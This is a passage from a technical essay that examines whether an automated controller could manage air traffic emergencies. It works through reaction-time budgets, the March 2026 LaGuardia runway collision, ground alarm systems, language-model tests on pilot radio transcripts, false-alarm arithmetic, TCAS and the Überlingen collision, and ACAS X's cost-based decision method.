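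The other terms vary widely. In the minute before the collision at LaGuardia Airport in March 2026 (described in the next part), a vehicle's crew waited 23 seconds for the tower to answer a call. Another crew took 12 seconds to reply to the controller's question, but began reading back a clearance within about 3 seconds of receiving it. The controller needed at least 8 seconds to start correcting a mistaken clearance. Designers of airborne collision avoidance equipment assume that pilots begin to respond to the equipment's first order within 5 seconds.

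The table below combines some of these figures with an assumed 6 seconds for speaking the instruction. The second column is for a program that receives positions broadcast every second and decides almost at once.

| Step | Human controller | Fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 s, one turn of a long-range radar | 1 s |
| Decision | 8 s | 1 s |
| Transmission | 6 s | 6 s |
| Pilot's understanding | 5 s | 5 s |
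| Manoeuvre | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | 61 s | 43 s |
| Distance closed meanwhile | 16 nautical miles | 11.5 nautical miles |

Keeping the aircraft the full 5 miles apart until they have 1,000 feet of vertical separation adds another 5 miles to each distance. The program saves 18 seconds out of 61, and the radio, the pilot and the aircraft take up nearly all of the rest. If the program had to wait 20 seconds for a human consultant's answer, its total would rise to 63 seconds, 2 seconds longer than the controller working alone. A better plan saves about as much time as a faster decision. Sending the second jet down as well would take another 6-second call but cut the manoeuvre from 30 seconds to about 18.

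Head-on meetings at the same height are unusual, because opposing traffic normally flies at different levels. Blind-spot incidents are more typical. In 34 of the 50 in Blajev's study, the two aircraft were 1,000 feet apart vertically when the controller gave the instruction. An aircraft that starts to climb at 2,000 feet a minute reaches its neighbour's level in 30 seconds. According to the table, a human controller's order to stop the climb takes effect after 31 seconds, and the fast program's after 13. In 13 seconds the aircraft climbs a little over 400 feet. Separation is lost in both cases, but with the program the aircraft are still more than 500 feet apart vertically.

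It would be better still to check the instruction before giving it, and there was usually time. In 27 of the 50 cases, the controller was trying to get an aircraft to its flight-plan level or to the level at which it had to leave the sector. In 17, the pilot had asked to climb or descend. Ten more seconds of checking would have done no harm in cases like these. Only four of the instructions were meant to solve another conflict.

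In Blajev's en route sample, controllers often ran out of time once a conflict had formed, and their last-moment attempts to prevent a collision failed in 62 of 93 cases. On-board equipment then resolved 31 of the 62, and another 13 turned out not to need it. In the remaining 18, no defence worked and the aircraft missed each other by luck, which the study calls "Providence". All but one of these 18 involved an aircraft entering restricted airspace. The failure rate was much lower around airports, at 29%, and on runways, at 24%. Slower speeds may be part of the reason, but the incidents also began in different ways. These percentages don't measure how often controllers fail in general, because incidents that are resolved quickly tend not to be classed as severe.

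Providers reported high workload in only a small share of the severe incidents: 16 of the 97 en route, 12 of the 147 around airports and 3 of the 47 on runways. They reported too little work in four en route cases, and in two of those only luck prevented a collision. Some investigations probably don't record workload. Even so, reducing the workload of busy controllers would not prevent most of these incidents, whereas a check on every clearance would work just as well when traffic is light.

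Having plenty of time does not help if a crew misses or misreads part of a message. Six of the nine severe en route incidents in which an aircraft left its assigned height came from miscommunication. In the collision near Reagan National, one controller was handling both the airliners and the helicopters. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates US accidents, reports that about two minutes before the collision, with the aircraft still 6.5 nautical miles apart, the controller told the army helicopter's crew about a jet "circling to runway three three". The NTSB also noted that the word "circling" is missing from the message on the helicopter's cockpit recording. That word would have told the crew that the jet was not flying straight in. Crews can also misread text messages. In two of the European incidents, they misread a data-link clearance and flew into restricted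 airspace.

### LaGuardia, 22 March 2026

A regional jet arriving from Montreal struck a fire engine crossing its runway in New York at 23:37 on a wet night. Both pilots died and 39 people went to hospital. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives a timeline based on radio recordings, flight data, tracking data and video.

The fire engine was on its way to another emergency. Cooper reports in *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision* that a United Airlines flight had twice aborted its take-off and then reported an odour that was making flight attendants ill. The crew declared an emergency at 23:31:42, and seven vehicles set out to help. Their route crossed runway 4 at taxiway D.

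The two controllers in the tower had 18 and 19 years' experience. The ground controller, who was also in charge of the shift, was coordinating the response with the United crew, the ramp staff and the fire service, so the local controller, who was responsible for the runways, gave instructions on both radio frequencies. Funk (2026) reports in *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* that delays had more than doubled the number of flights scheduled after 10 p.m. A dozen flights had landed since 11 p.m.

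| Time | Seconds to impact | What happened | Jet's distance from taxiway D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | 137 | The local controller clears the jet to land on runway 4 | About 5 miles from the runway |
| 23:35:47 | 97 | Truck 7 calls the tower, but another transmission blocks the call | 3.7 nautical miles |
| 23:36:21 | 63 | Truck 7 calls again, then arranges for Truck 1 to do the talking | 2.3 nautical miles |
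| 23:36:44 | 40 | The controller asks which vehicle needs to cross | 1.5 nautical miles |
| 23:36:51 | 33 | Red lights in the taxiway come on to warn of the landing jet | 1.2 nautical miles |
| 23:36:56 | 28 | Truck 1 replies, then asks to cross runway 4 at taxiway D | About 1 nautical mile |
| 23:37:04 | 20 | The controller clears Truck 1 and the other vehicles to cross | 4,400 feet |
| 23:37:07 | 17 | Truck 1 reads back the clearance and starts to move | 3,700 feet |
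| 23:37:12 | 12 | The controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then immediately tells Truck 1 to stop | 2,550 feet |
| 23:37:17 | 7 | The jet's main wheels touch down; the truck passes the holding line at 24 mph | 1,450 feet |
| 23:37:20 | 4 | The controller tells Truck 1 to stop again; the jet begins braking | Under 1,000 feet |
| 23:37:22 | 2 | The truck enters the runway at 30 mph | 400 feet |
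| 23:37:24 | 0 | The jet hits the truck; its last recorded speed is 90 knots | None |

The tower's surface radar gave no alarm, because the vehicles had no transponders and it could not track them individually. The red lights worked as designed, staying on until about three seconds before the collision and then going out just ahead of the jet. John Cox, a former airline pilot, told Newsday (2026) that the truck should not have passed them, whatever the controller had said. Another safety expert, Jeff Guzzetti, thought the lights may have been hard to see on dark, wet pavement.

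The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. In late August, ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reported that the final report would take another 12 to 24 months and that the FAA was trying to dismiss two other LaGuardia controllers, who had allegedly left work about an hour early that night, before the crash. If they were scheduled to work at the time of the collision, the tower could have had more help, although the NTSB noted in April that two controllers were standard for the shift.

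### What a faster decision-maker could have changed

The best chance to prevent the collision came before 23:37:04, and it depended more on remembering an earlier clearance than on reacting quickly. The controller had cleared the jet to land on runway 4 less than two minutes before clearing the truck to cross the same runway. A program that compared each new clearance with those still in force would have found the conflict immediately. It would not have needed to track the truck, because its crew had just told the tower which runway they wanted to cross and where. The program could have told the crew to hold their position, which would have delayed the response at the terminal by perhaps half a minute.

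Controllers did not detect the potential conflict in 18 of Europe's 47 severe runway incursions in 2024. About 11 of the 18 arose from the controllers' own instructions to aircraft or vehicles, so a program that checked those instructions might have caught some of them. Most of the others began when a pilot or driver went somewhere without clearance, and a program would have needed to detect that movement.

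At least 8 seconds passed between the mistaken clearance and the first order to stop. The truck did not move for the first 3 seconds, so a program that detected the error within a second or two could have stopped it before it set off.

Transmitting the instruction to stop also took longer than necessary. The controller spoke to another aircraft first, and the first "stop, stop, stop" did not name the truck. One of the two firefighters in Truck 1 heard it but did not know who it was for. He understood only when he heard the truck's call sign, and then noticed that they were already on the runway. A program could always put the call sign first, but it could not speak while someone else was using the frequency. A minute and a half earlier, a blocked call had delayed the convoy.

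The truck's weight would have limited how quickly it could stop, whoever was making the decisions. Cox doubted that it could have stopped even if the driver had braked at the first call, since it reached 29 mph before entering the runway. The timeline suggests that it might have, because the truck reached that speed only by the second call. At the first, it was moving at between 10 and 20 mph and was roughly 280 to 400 feet from the edge of the runway. At 20 mph, with two seconds to react and fairly gentle braking, it would have needed about 125 feet to stop. Even as late as the first call, an order that the crew understood at once would probably have stopped the truck in time.

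### Slow emergencies and the fast ones they cause

The United crew's emergency had lasted nearly six minutes when the jet hit the truck. Their aircraft was on the ground, and the ground controller had time to discuss it with several people. Many emergencies aboard a single aircraft also leave time to respond. A sick passenger needs an airport within tens of minutes, and a crew that is careful about fuel sees a shortage coming. An airliner that loses one of two engines can fly on the other. The worst exceptions develop very quickly. US Airways Flight 1549 ditched in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after losing thrust in both engines.

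An emergency that develops slowly can still leave other people little time to act. The odour on the United flight occupied one of the two controllers, and seven vehicles headed towards an active runway in response. Storms can also create a second emergency, when a controller guiding one aircraft around the weather turns it towards another. Because one emergency can cause another, multiplying their separate rates would understate how often two occur at once.

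The table gives rough times for the main kinds of event. The time for consultation depends on how long the options remain available, and for a conflict that depends on when someone notices it.

| Situation | Time before options close | Can a program ask a person first? |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching storm, or failed flight-plan processing as in Britain in 2023 | Hours | Yes |
| Sick passenger, low fuel, one failed engine | Usually tens of minutes | Yes, about where that aircraft should go |
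| Conflict that software predicts eight minutes ahead | Several minutes | Yes |
| Smoke, fire or loss of all engines | Minutes | Only while it is already clearing other traffic away |
| Vehicle waiting to cross a runway | Until the controller clears it | Yes, since the vehicle can wait |
| Aircraft climbing towards a close neighbour, or a truck moving towards an occupied runway | Under 30 seconds | No |
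| Radar and radio both lost | None | Asking would not help |

While a program waits for advice about one aircraft, it still has to control the others. If it asks where to send a flight with a sick passenger, the answer can take two minutes, but another crew may ask to climb after ten seconds. LaGuardia's controllers divided the work in much this way. One managed the emergency, and the other, who managed the remaining traffic, made the mistake.

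## Detecting that something has gone wrong

Today's ground-based alarms check traffic for a short list of dangers, and controllers have to notice everything else. An AI controller would need similar alarms or would have to detect every danger itself. Either way, it could respond only to dangers that showed up in its data.

### Short-term conflict alert

Short-term conflict alert is the ground alarm for aircraft in flight that are getting too close. It repeats four steps as new positions arrive:

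1. It takes in position reports from radar and from the aircraft's own broadcasts.
2. It joins each aircraft's recent positions into a track, which gives a speed, a direction and a rate of climb or descent.
3. It extends the tracks forward by up to about two minutes and calculates how close each pair will come.
4. If a pair will come closer than a set threshold, it sounds an alarm and marks the two aircraft on the controller's display.

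In the simplest version, the tracks continue in straight lines. If **r** is one aircraft's position relative to the other and **v** is its relative velocity, the two are closest after a time

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|².

Suppose two jets are flying at the same height at 480 knots, one east and one north. The eastbound jet is 16 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, and the northbound jet is 12 miles from it. They are 20 miles apart now, but they will break the 5-mile minimum in about 83 seconds and be 2.8 miles apart after 105 seconds. The human controller in the earlier time budget needed 61 seconds, so an alarm now would come early enough.

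The alarm doesn't normally include a suggested remedy. Controllers usually turn one of the aircraft, because the onboard collision avoidance equipment gives only climb and descent instructions, and a turn cannot conflict with them.

A track shows what an aircraft is doing, which may differ from what its crew is about to do. If a jet is climbing to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft, software that projects the climb forward can raise a false collision alarm. Designers can prevent this by giving the software the level the jet is cleared to and ending the projected climb there. But if the crew misheard the level and keeps climbing, the alarm comes late.

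A controller's mistake also does not show in the radar tracks until an aircraft acts on it. In the typical blind-spot incident, an aircraft needs about 30 seconds to climb to its neighbour's level. If the radar updates every 12 seconds, waiting for two new positions to confirm the climb could take 24 of those 30 seconds.

### Looking further ahead

A longer look-ahead gives controllers more time but makes the prediction less accurate. If the estimated direction of a 480-knot jet is off by 2 degrees, its predicted position will be off by about half a mile after two minutes and more than 2 miles after eight. Turns and speed changes add to the error.

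The table shows the effect under the simple assumption that the typical error (one standard deviation) in the predicted passing distance grows by half a mile per minute. The designer wants the alarm to catch about 98% of pairs that will actually pass 3 miles apart. The last column shows how often the alarm also goes off for harmless pairs, which will pass 7 miles apart.

| Look-ahead | Typical error | Threshold needed | Harmless pairs flagged |
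|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 miles | 4 miles | Almost none |
| 2 minutes | 1 mile | 5 miles | 2% |
| 4 minutes | 2 miles | 7 miles | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 4 miles | 11 miles | 84% |

Keeping the threshold at 5 miles for the eight-minute prediction would cut the false alarms to 31%, but the alarm would miss 31% of the dangerous pairs. At one minute nearly every alarm is genuine, but many come too late for a controller who needs 61 seconds. Two minutes is a reasonable compromise for an alarm that interrupts people. Maastricht's ARGOS is meant to predict eight minutes ahead, and it can use a wide margin because a false prediction there leads to a small detour.

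### Why the surface alarm stayed silent at LaGuardia

Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X) does a similar job on runways and taxiways. *Trackers will be added to emergency vehicles at LaGuardia* (Shipkowski, 2026) reports that 35 US airports have it. It combines surface radar with broadcast positions, approach radar data, and transponder signals that several ground antennas pick up. It uses these to draw a map for the tower, and it sounds an alarm if it predicts a collision.

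None of the seven emergency vehicles at LaGuardia had a transponder, so ASDE-X had to rely on radar echoes. The NTSB found that the radar detected the vehicles only intermittently while they waited close together, and that their echoes kept merging and separating. The software could not form reliable tracks from these echoes, and at the time of the collision it displayed two targets instead of seven. It could not predict the collision because it had a track for the jet but not for the truck.

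The same system did switch on the red lights in the taxiway. They need only the landing aircraft's track, because they come on at every equipped crossing whether or not anything is waiting there.

Even a better decision-maker could not have predicted the collision from those two targets alone. It would have needed other data, some of which existed. The landing clearance and the truck's request to cross were both made over the radio. A tablet in the truck showed the positions of the truck, aircraft and other vehicles. It could warn the crew that they were nearing a runway, but not that a collision was coming.

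It is less clear that transponders would have prevented the crash. Two days afterwards, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy thought they should be standard equipment, but that more work was needed to determine whether an alert could have helped. The timeline gives some reason to doubt it. The truck set off only about five seconds before the controller first told it to stop, and until it moved, its track would have given no sign of a collision. An alarm might have sounded two or three seconds before the controller's first instruction.

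### Equipment changes since the crash

The FAA was already promoting vehicle transponders in 2025, but it still only recommends them for airports' own vehicles and offers grants to help pay for them. Five weeks after the crash, the Port Authority, which runs LaGuardia, Kennedy and Newark, announced that it would put transponders on rescue vehicles at all three airports. In May, the FAA committed $16.5 million to equip about 1,900 of its own vehicles and said that more than 50 airports had expressed interest in doing the same (FAA, 2026). AirPro News' *FAA Awards $1.1 Billion in Airport Improvement Grants* (2026) lists vehicle transponders among the projects funded in September.

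More towers are also getting surface displays. According to the FAA's *Enhancing Surface Safety*, 44 airports have ASDE-X or a similar system, and the agency plans to install a simpler one at 220 more by the end of 2028. *FAA Activates 100th Surface Awareness Initiative System* (AirPro News, 2026) reports that the hundredth was running by mid-September. The simpler system tracks aircraft and vehicles by their own broadcasts, so a truck without a transponder would probably not appear. LaGuardia's equipment shows such a truck as an unlabelled blue diamond. The two programmes cover every tower the FAA operates, but those are only about half of the country's 520 or so.

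Newark received a new surface radar in August to replace 30-year-old technology (Revell, 2026, *Major US airport getting new tech to prevent runway incidents*). The same month, two senators introduced a bill that would set up a task force on driver training and let airports spend existing federal funds on surface-safety technology (Walsh, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Airport Surface Safety*).

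Another approach is to warn pilots directly. Honeywell's SURF-A gives a crew a spoken and a visual alert when their aircraft is on course for a collision on the runway. *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Honeywell and the city of Phoenix plan to study SURF-A with ground vehicles. A direct alert saves the time a controller would need to notice the danger and call the crew, but it still requires the ground vehicle's position.

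### Learning what normal traffic looks like

Conflict alert and ASDE-X detect dangers that their designers defined. In learned anomaly detection, developers instead train a model on past tracks to predict how an aircraft in a given place usually moves. The program then scores each new track by how far it departs from the prediction and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Suppose past arrivals averaged 1,600 feet in height at 5 miles from the runway, with a standard deviation of 100 feet. An aircraft at 1,100 feet at that distance is five standard deviations below average and gets a score of 5. A practical model would combine height with speed, direction and many other measurements, but the principle is the same. The developers might set the threshold so that only one ordinary flight in 1,000 scores above it.

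This method can flag a problem that nobody thought to define. However, it scores how unusual a track is, and unusual tracks are often safe. A crew that correctly breaks off a landing because the runway is occupied departs sharply from the normal path. Conversely, the jet at LaGuardia flew an ordinary approach, and the truck followed an ordinary crossing route. Only the combination was dangerous, so a model that scored each track separately would probably have missed it.

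Training data can also include dangerous practices. A model trained on traffic near Reagan National before the 2025 collision could have learned that close passes between airliners and helicopters were normal there.

### Language models that follow the radio

Tracks alone can't show that a pilot has misheard a runway number. Two recent projects therefore add radio calls.

In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) studied Half Moon Bay Airport in California, which has no tower. Pilots there announce their positions to one another on a shared frequency. The paper describes a system for reviewing flights afterwards. Speech recognition software transcribes the calls, and a general-purpose model receives the transcript along with the weather, the aircraft's tracks and a chart of the area. The model returns a label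 and a short explanation.

Given the full set of inputs for one real recording, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly found that an aircraft had turned towards the runway in front of another that had the right of way. This was a fairly easy test, because the pilot with the right of way had complained about it on the radio.

The main test used only transcripts and weather reports from 94 invented scenarios. GPT-4o wrote the transcripts, and people with flying experience checked them. Six models classified each scenario as normal or dangerous. Their scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's labels for a class that are correct) and recall (the share of that class that the model finds), and a perfect score is 1. Every model scored above 0.85 with its best prompt, and the highest score was 0.964.

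The errors differed more than the scores suggest. The table gives each model's errors with its best prompt.

| Model | Dangers missed, out of 63 | False alarms, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 0 |

These results are promising for a tool that picks out recordings for an expert to review, but they are weak evidence about a live alarm. Choosing each model's best prompt on the test scenarios inflates its score, and invented transcripts lack much of the noise and odd timing of real radio. The sample is also so small that a model with no false alarms in 31 normal scenarios could still have a false alarm rate of 9%. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 normal scenarios without a false alarm. Newer models may do better, but this test is too small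 to show whether they are good enough for a live alarm.

The models were worse at judging urgency. When they had to distinguish imminent dangers from those that pilots could still resolve themselves, the best macro F1 fell to 0.83. On some types of scenario, such as a conflict during an aborted landing, accuracy ranged from almost zero to perfect depending on the model. An automated controller would need to make this distinction to decide whether it had time to ask anyone. The models took about 2 to 7.5 seconds on average to answer.

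The main result of *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) concerns speed. The paper presents a free simulator for testing warning systems that combine radio, cameras and broadcast positions. In one scenario, the tower clears an aircraft to land on runway 01. The pilot reads back runway 19, the controller misses the error, and another aircraft then gets clearance to take off from runway 01.

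In tests of a sample system on four kinds of runway conflict, with 10 runs of each, the first warning came on average 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Fixed rules triggered the warnings, for example when the runway was occupied and an arriving aircraft was at most 8 seconds away. A language model only helped with the wording. Speech recognition took 5.9 seconds from the start of a transmission, which probably includes some of the time spent speaking the message. Image recognition took only 0.4 seconds, but the cameras typically first detected an object at about 125 metres, which a landing jet covers in 2 seconds.

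At LaGuardia, a warning 7.7 seconds after the mistaken clearance would have come just as the controller was about to correct it. Garib and colleagues had not tried to make their system fast, so others could probably shorten this delay. They published no rates of missed or false alarms and had not yet run trials with pilots or controllers.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 flight in 10,000 is in danger, and that a detector catches 99% of those flights and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million flights, it would catch 99 of the 100 in danger and wrongly flag about 1,000 safe ones. Only about 9% of its alarms (99 of 1,099) would be correct.

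Catching every dangerous flight would hardly change that figure. Reducing the false alarms would change it a great deal:

| Safe flights wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 91% |

Severe incidents are rarer than in this example. At Europe's 2024 rate of about 27 per million flights, fewer than 3% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In the Half Moon Bay test, by contrast, two-thirds of the scenarios were dangerous. If only 1 in 10,000 had been, about one in 650 alarms from the best-scoring model, Qwen, would have been correct. Danger as that study defines it is more common in practice than 1 in 10,000, because the definition includes missed position calls.

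The effect of a 0.1% false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per flight or per check. Europe has about 30,000 flights a day, so 0.1% of flights would mean about 30 false alarms a day across the continent, which controllers could easily handle. But a detector that checks a two-hour flight every 12 seconds makes 600 checks. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of checks, and its errors were independent, 45% of safe flights of that length would set off at least one false alarm.

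Checking every alarm may take a controller little time. At 20 seconds each, 11 alarms, of which one is real, take under four minutes. The greater risk is that after ten false alarms the controller checks the eleventh slowly or not at all. An alarm that shows the reason for it, such as "truck cleared onto runway 4, jet one mile out", is much quicker to check than one that shows only a score.

A second detector can do some of the checking. If it also catches 99% of dangers and wrongly confirms only 1% of the false alarms, about 91% of the alarms that pass both are right. This works only if the two make different mistakes. Two programs that use the same false satellite positions could both be wrong.

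A machine won't start ignoring alarms after many false ones, but at 9% accuracy, a machine that acts on every alarm acts unnecessarily about ten times for each time it is right. Whether that is acceptable depends on the action. Holding a truck short of a runway delays it by half a minute, so ten needless holds are acceptable to prevent a collision. Ordering a jet to abandon its landing puts it back among other traffic, and a sharp turn in a busy sector can create a new conflict. At this accuracy, acting makes sense only if the harm it prevents in a real case is more than ten times the harm it does in a false one. A program should therefore require stronger evidence before taking a riskier action.

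### Known dangers and unfamiliar situations

Recognising a known danger is a different task from recognising that a situation is unfamiliar. Darrell and colleagues drew their scenarios from 12 categories and described the main kinds of danger in the prompt. Garib and colleagues left out mechanical failures. High scores on these tests show that a program can find listed dangers, but not whether it can recognise an unfamiliar situation.

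A program that can only classify situations as "normal" or "danger" has no category for one unlike anything in its training, and it may choose one of the two with high confidence. An anomaly score is better suited to such situations, but it reflects only the data that the designers chose to include. A survey aircraft flying back and forth over a town may get a high score even though it is safe. If an airliner has smoke in the cabin, it may still follow an ordinary track until its crew calls for help.

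General-purpose models might do better because they have learned about far more than air traffic. The Half Moon Bay prompt also asked whether a situation deserved a warning for any reason, so the models could report dangers that the prompt did not list. A fair test would remove one category of danger from the prompt and count how often the models still flagged dangers of that kind.

A program that detects a known danger can respond at once with a manoeuvre that its developers have tested. In an unfamiliar situation, it is usually safer to leave more space between aircraft, delay optional clearances and call a person while there is still time. These precautions cause little disruption, so the program can take them on weaker evidence.

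Some warning signs show that data are unreliable without showing why. If radar and an aircraft's own broadcast put it a mile apart, at least one is wrong, whether the cause is spoofing or a faulty receiver. A similar sign appeared on ASDE-X at LaGuardia, where echoes kept merging and separating beside a runway in use. A program could have responded by refusing all crossings until someone confirmed that no aircraft was about to land, which would have prevented the collision. But echoes may merge whenever several vehicles without transponders wait together, and most of those refusals would be unnecessary.

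## Collision avoidance that acts without a controller

Airliners already carry a system that handles one kind of emergency without waiting for a controller. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects that another aircraft is about to come dangerously close, chooses a manoeuvre and orders the pilots to fly it, without anyone reviewing the decision first. The controller normally learns of the manoeuvre only when the crew have time to report it. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) puts the number of aircraft with the current type, TCAS II, at 25,000 or more. In most of them, the pilots still move the controls.

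The idea dates from the 1950s, but false alarms delayed it for decades. According to an FAA booklet, prototypes of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked properly in staged encounters, but in normal airline service they would have given so many needless alarms near busy airports that crews would have stopped trusting them. They also protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment. In the mid-1970s engineers removed that restriction by using the transponders that most aircraft already carried for ground radar. After an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made TCAS compulsory for larger airliners in US airspace.

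### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

The equipment repeats these steps about once a second:

1. It sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Each reply contains that aircraft's height, and the delay before the reply arrives gives its distance.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to closest approach. Two jets 12 nautical miles apart, flying head-on at 480 knots each, have 45 seconds.
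3. If that time falls below a threshold, and the aircraft are also close in height or soon will be, a voice in the cockpit announces "Traffic, traffic". This warning prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre.
4. If the time falls below a shorter threshold, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. It projects both a climb and a descent at 1,500 feet a minute and normally picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap. It then selects the gentlest order in that direction that still leaves enough room, which may be just to level off.
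5. If the other aircraft has TCAS too, the two sets of equipment exchange messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other down.

The exchange needs a rule for which aircraft chooses first. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that each transponder has a numerical address and that the aircraft with the lower address chooses first. Its equipment selects an order and sends the other aircraft "do not climb" or "do not descend". The other aircraft must then choose a compatible order.

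Dividing distance by closing speed gives a misleading answer when one aircraft creeps up on another. At 1.2 nautical miles and a closing speed of 20 knots, the result is a comfortable 216 seconds, yet a small turn could bring the two together far sooner. TCAS therefore uses

t = (r − D²/r) / v,

where r is the distance, v is the closing speed and D is a safety distance, 1.1 nautical miles at airliners' cruising heights. For the slow overtake this gives about 35 seconds, which is short enough for an advisory.

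The thresholds grow with height:

| Height | Traffic warning | Resolution advisory | Vertical gap sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above ground | 20 s | None | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 feet |
| Up to about 5,000 feet | 30 s | 20 s | 300 feet |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 s | 25 s | 350 feet |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 s | 30 s | 400 feet |
| 20,000 to 42,000 feet | 48 s | 35 s | 600 feet |
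| Above 42,000 feet | 48 s | 35 s | 700 feet |

TCAS projections assume that the pilots take 5 seconds to react to the first order and then accelerate vertically at a quarter of g. A jet in level flight that responds this way gains about 700 feet in 35 seconds, but only about 460 feet if the pilots take 15 seconds to react. TCAS keeps recalculating and can strengthen or reverse the order, and pilots should respond to such a change within 2.5 seconds.

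Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision to about 1/8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and to about 1/62 if both have it and both crews obey it. TCAS also causes some close calls, but the FAA estimates that the total number of close calls is less than a tenth of what it would be without TCAS. Mid-air collisions involving airliners have fallen nearly a hundredfold per flight hour since 1970, to about one in 650 million hours. This fits the estimates, although other improvements also helped.

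TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In 2006, the transponder on a business jet stopped working over Brazil without the crew noticing. The jet collided with a Boeing 737, and all 154 people aboard the airliner died. TCAS also gives no avoidance instructions close to the ground, where a descent could be fatal, so it could not prevent the January 2025 collision near Reagan National. According to Katz and colleagues, the system performed as intended in that accident.

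### Überlingen and the precedence of advisories

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS issued an advisory to climb to the Tupolev and an advisory to descend to the Boeing. The controller did not know about either advisory and instructed the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

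The same thing had nearly happened over Japan 17 months earlier. The crew of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend, despite an advisory to climb, while a DC-10 in its path was descending on its own advisory. Both crews swerved at the last moment after seeing each other's aircraft. About 100 of the 677 people on the two aircraft were injured.

The danger at Überlingen arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed its advisory. The controller's instruction could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the advisories would have worked if both crews had followed them. Under today's rules, pilots must follow an advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, for example by stalling it. Once the crew report the advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until they report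 that the conflict is over.

Giving the equipment priority makes sense because it updates its data every second, while a typical ground system updates every 4 to 10 seconds. It has also already coordinated a direction with the other aircraft, and the controller may not know about this.

Überlingen also exposed a fault in the software. The version on both aircraft could reverse an order partway through an encounter, but not while they stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, as they do when descending together. EUROCONTROL counted eight more such cases in European airspace over the next five years. The next version, 7.1, detects that one aircraft is not complying and reverses the order to the one that is. It does so only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first order and at least 4 remain, because otherwise a crew could not respond properly. European rules made version 7.1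 compulsory on all large civil aeroplanes from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

A faster controller would still need a rule of precedence. In the earlier head-on example, the fast program, starting at the last possible moment, would finish speaking 35 seconds before the collision, just as TCAS would issue its own order at cruising height. An automated controller would therefore have to give way to TCAS as a person does, and it would need data showing when an advisory was in force. Aircraft transmit their advisories automatically, and some countries already display them to controllers, but the information can arrive several seconds late. Until it arrives, a turn is the safer instruction, as it is for human controllers.

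### ACAS X: calculating the rules from costs

Engineers wrote TCAS as a large set of if-then rules applied to straight-line projections. Changing one rule can alter collision risk and the number of alarms in ways that are hard to predict, so even small revisions need long analysis. In 2009 the FAA began funding a successor, ACAS X. Its designers specify how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out in advance what to do in every situation.

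The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices under uncertainty. It has four parts. For the version that gives climb and descent orders, Katz and colleagues describe them as follows:

- A state describes the situation in five quantities: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the advisory already in force and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.
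- The actions are the possible advisories, including none.
- Probabilities describe what may happen next. The other aircraft may speed up or slow its climb at random, and the pilots may take more or less time to respond.
- Costs express what the designers want to avoid. A collision has a very large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one.

Packing all horizontal movement into one number, the time remaining, keeps the set of states small enough to calculate. The computer then uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. The cost of taking action a in state s is

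Q(s, a) = c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where c(a) is the immediate cost of the action, P is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and V(s′) is the cost of the best action available there.

### A small worked example

Suppose height is measured in steps, and a collision occurs if both aircraft are on the same step when the time runs out. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for each turn with an advisory in force. Without an advisory, the height difference stays the same with probability 0.5 and moves one step up or down with probability 0.25 each. With a climb advisory, our aircraft rises one step relative to the other with probability 0.8, and the height difference stays the same with probability 0.2 because the pilots are slow.

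With one turn left and both aircraft at the same height, the penalty for waiting is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. The penalty for climbing is 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210, so the program orders a climb. If our aircraft is one step higher, the penalty is 250 for waiting and 10 for climbing. The program uses these results to calculate the penalties with two turns left, and so on. Each cell below gives the penalty for waiting, then for climbing.

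| Turns left | Same height | One step above | Two steps above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 / **210** | 250 / **10** | **0** / 10 |
| 2 | 110 / **60** | 57.5 / **12** | **2.5** / 10 |
| 3 | 36 / **31.6** | 21.6 / **14.4** | **4.3** / 10.5 |
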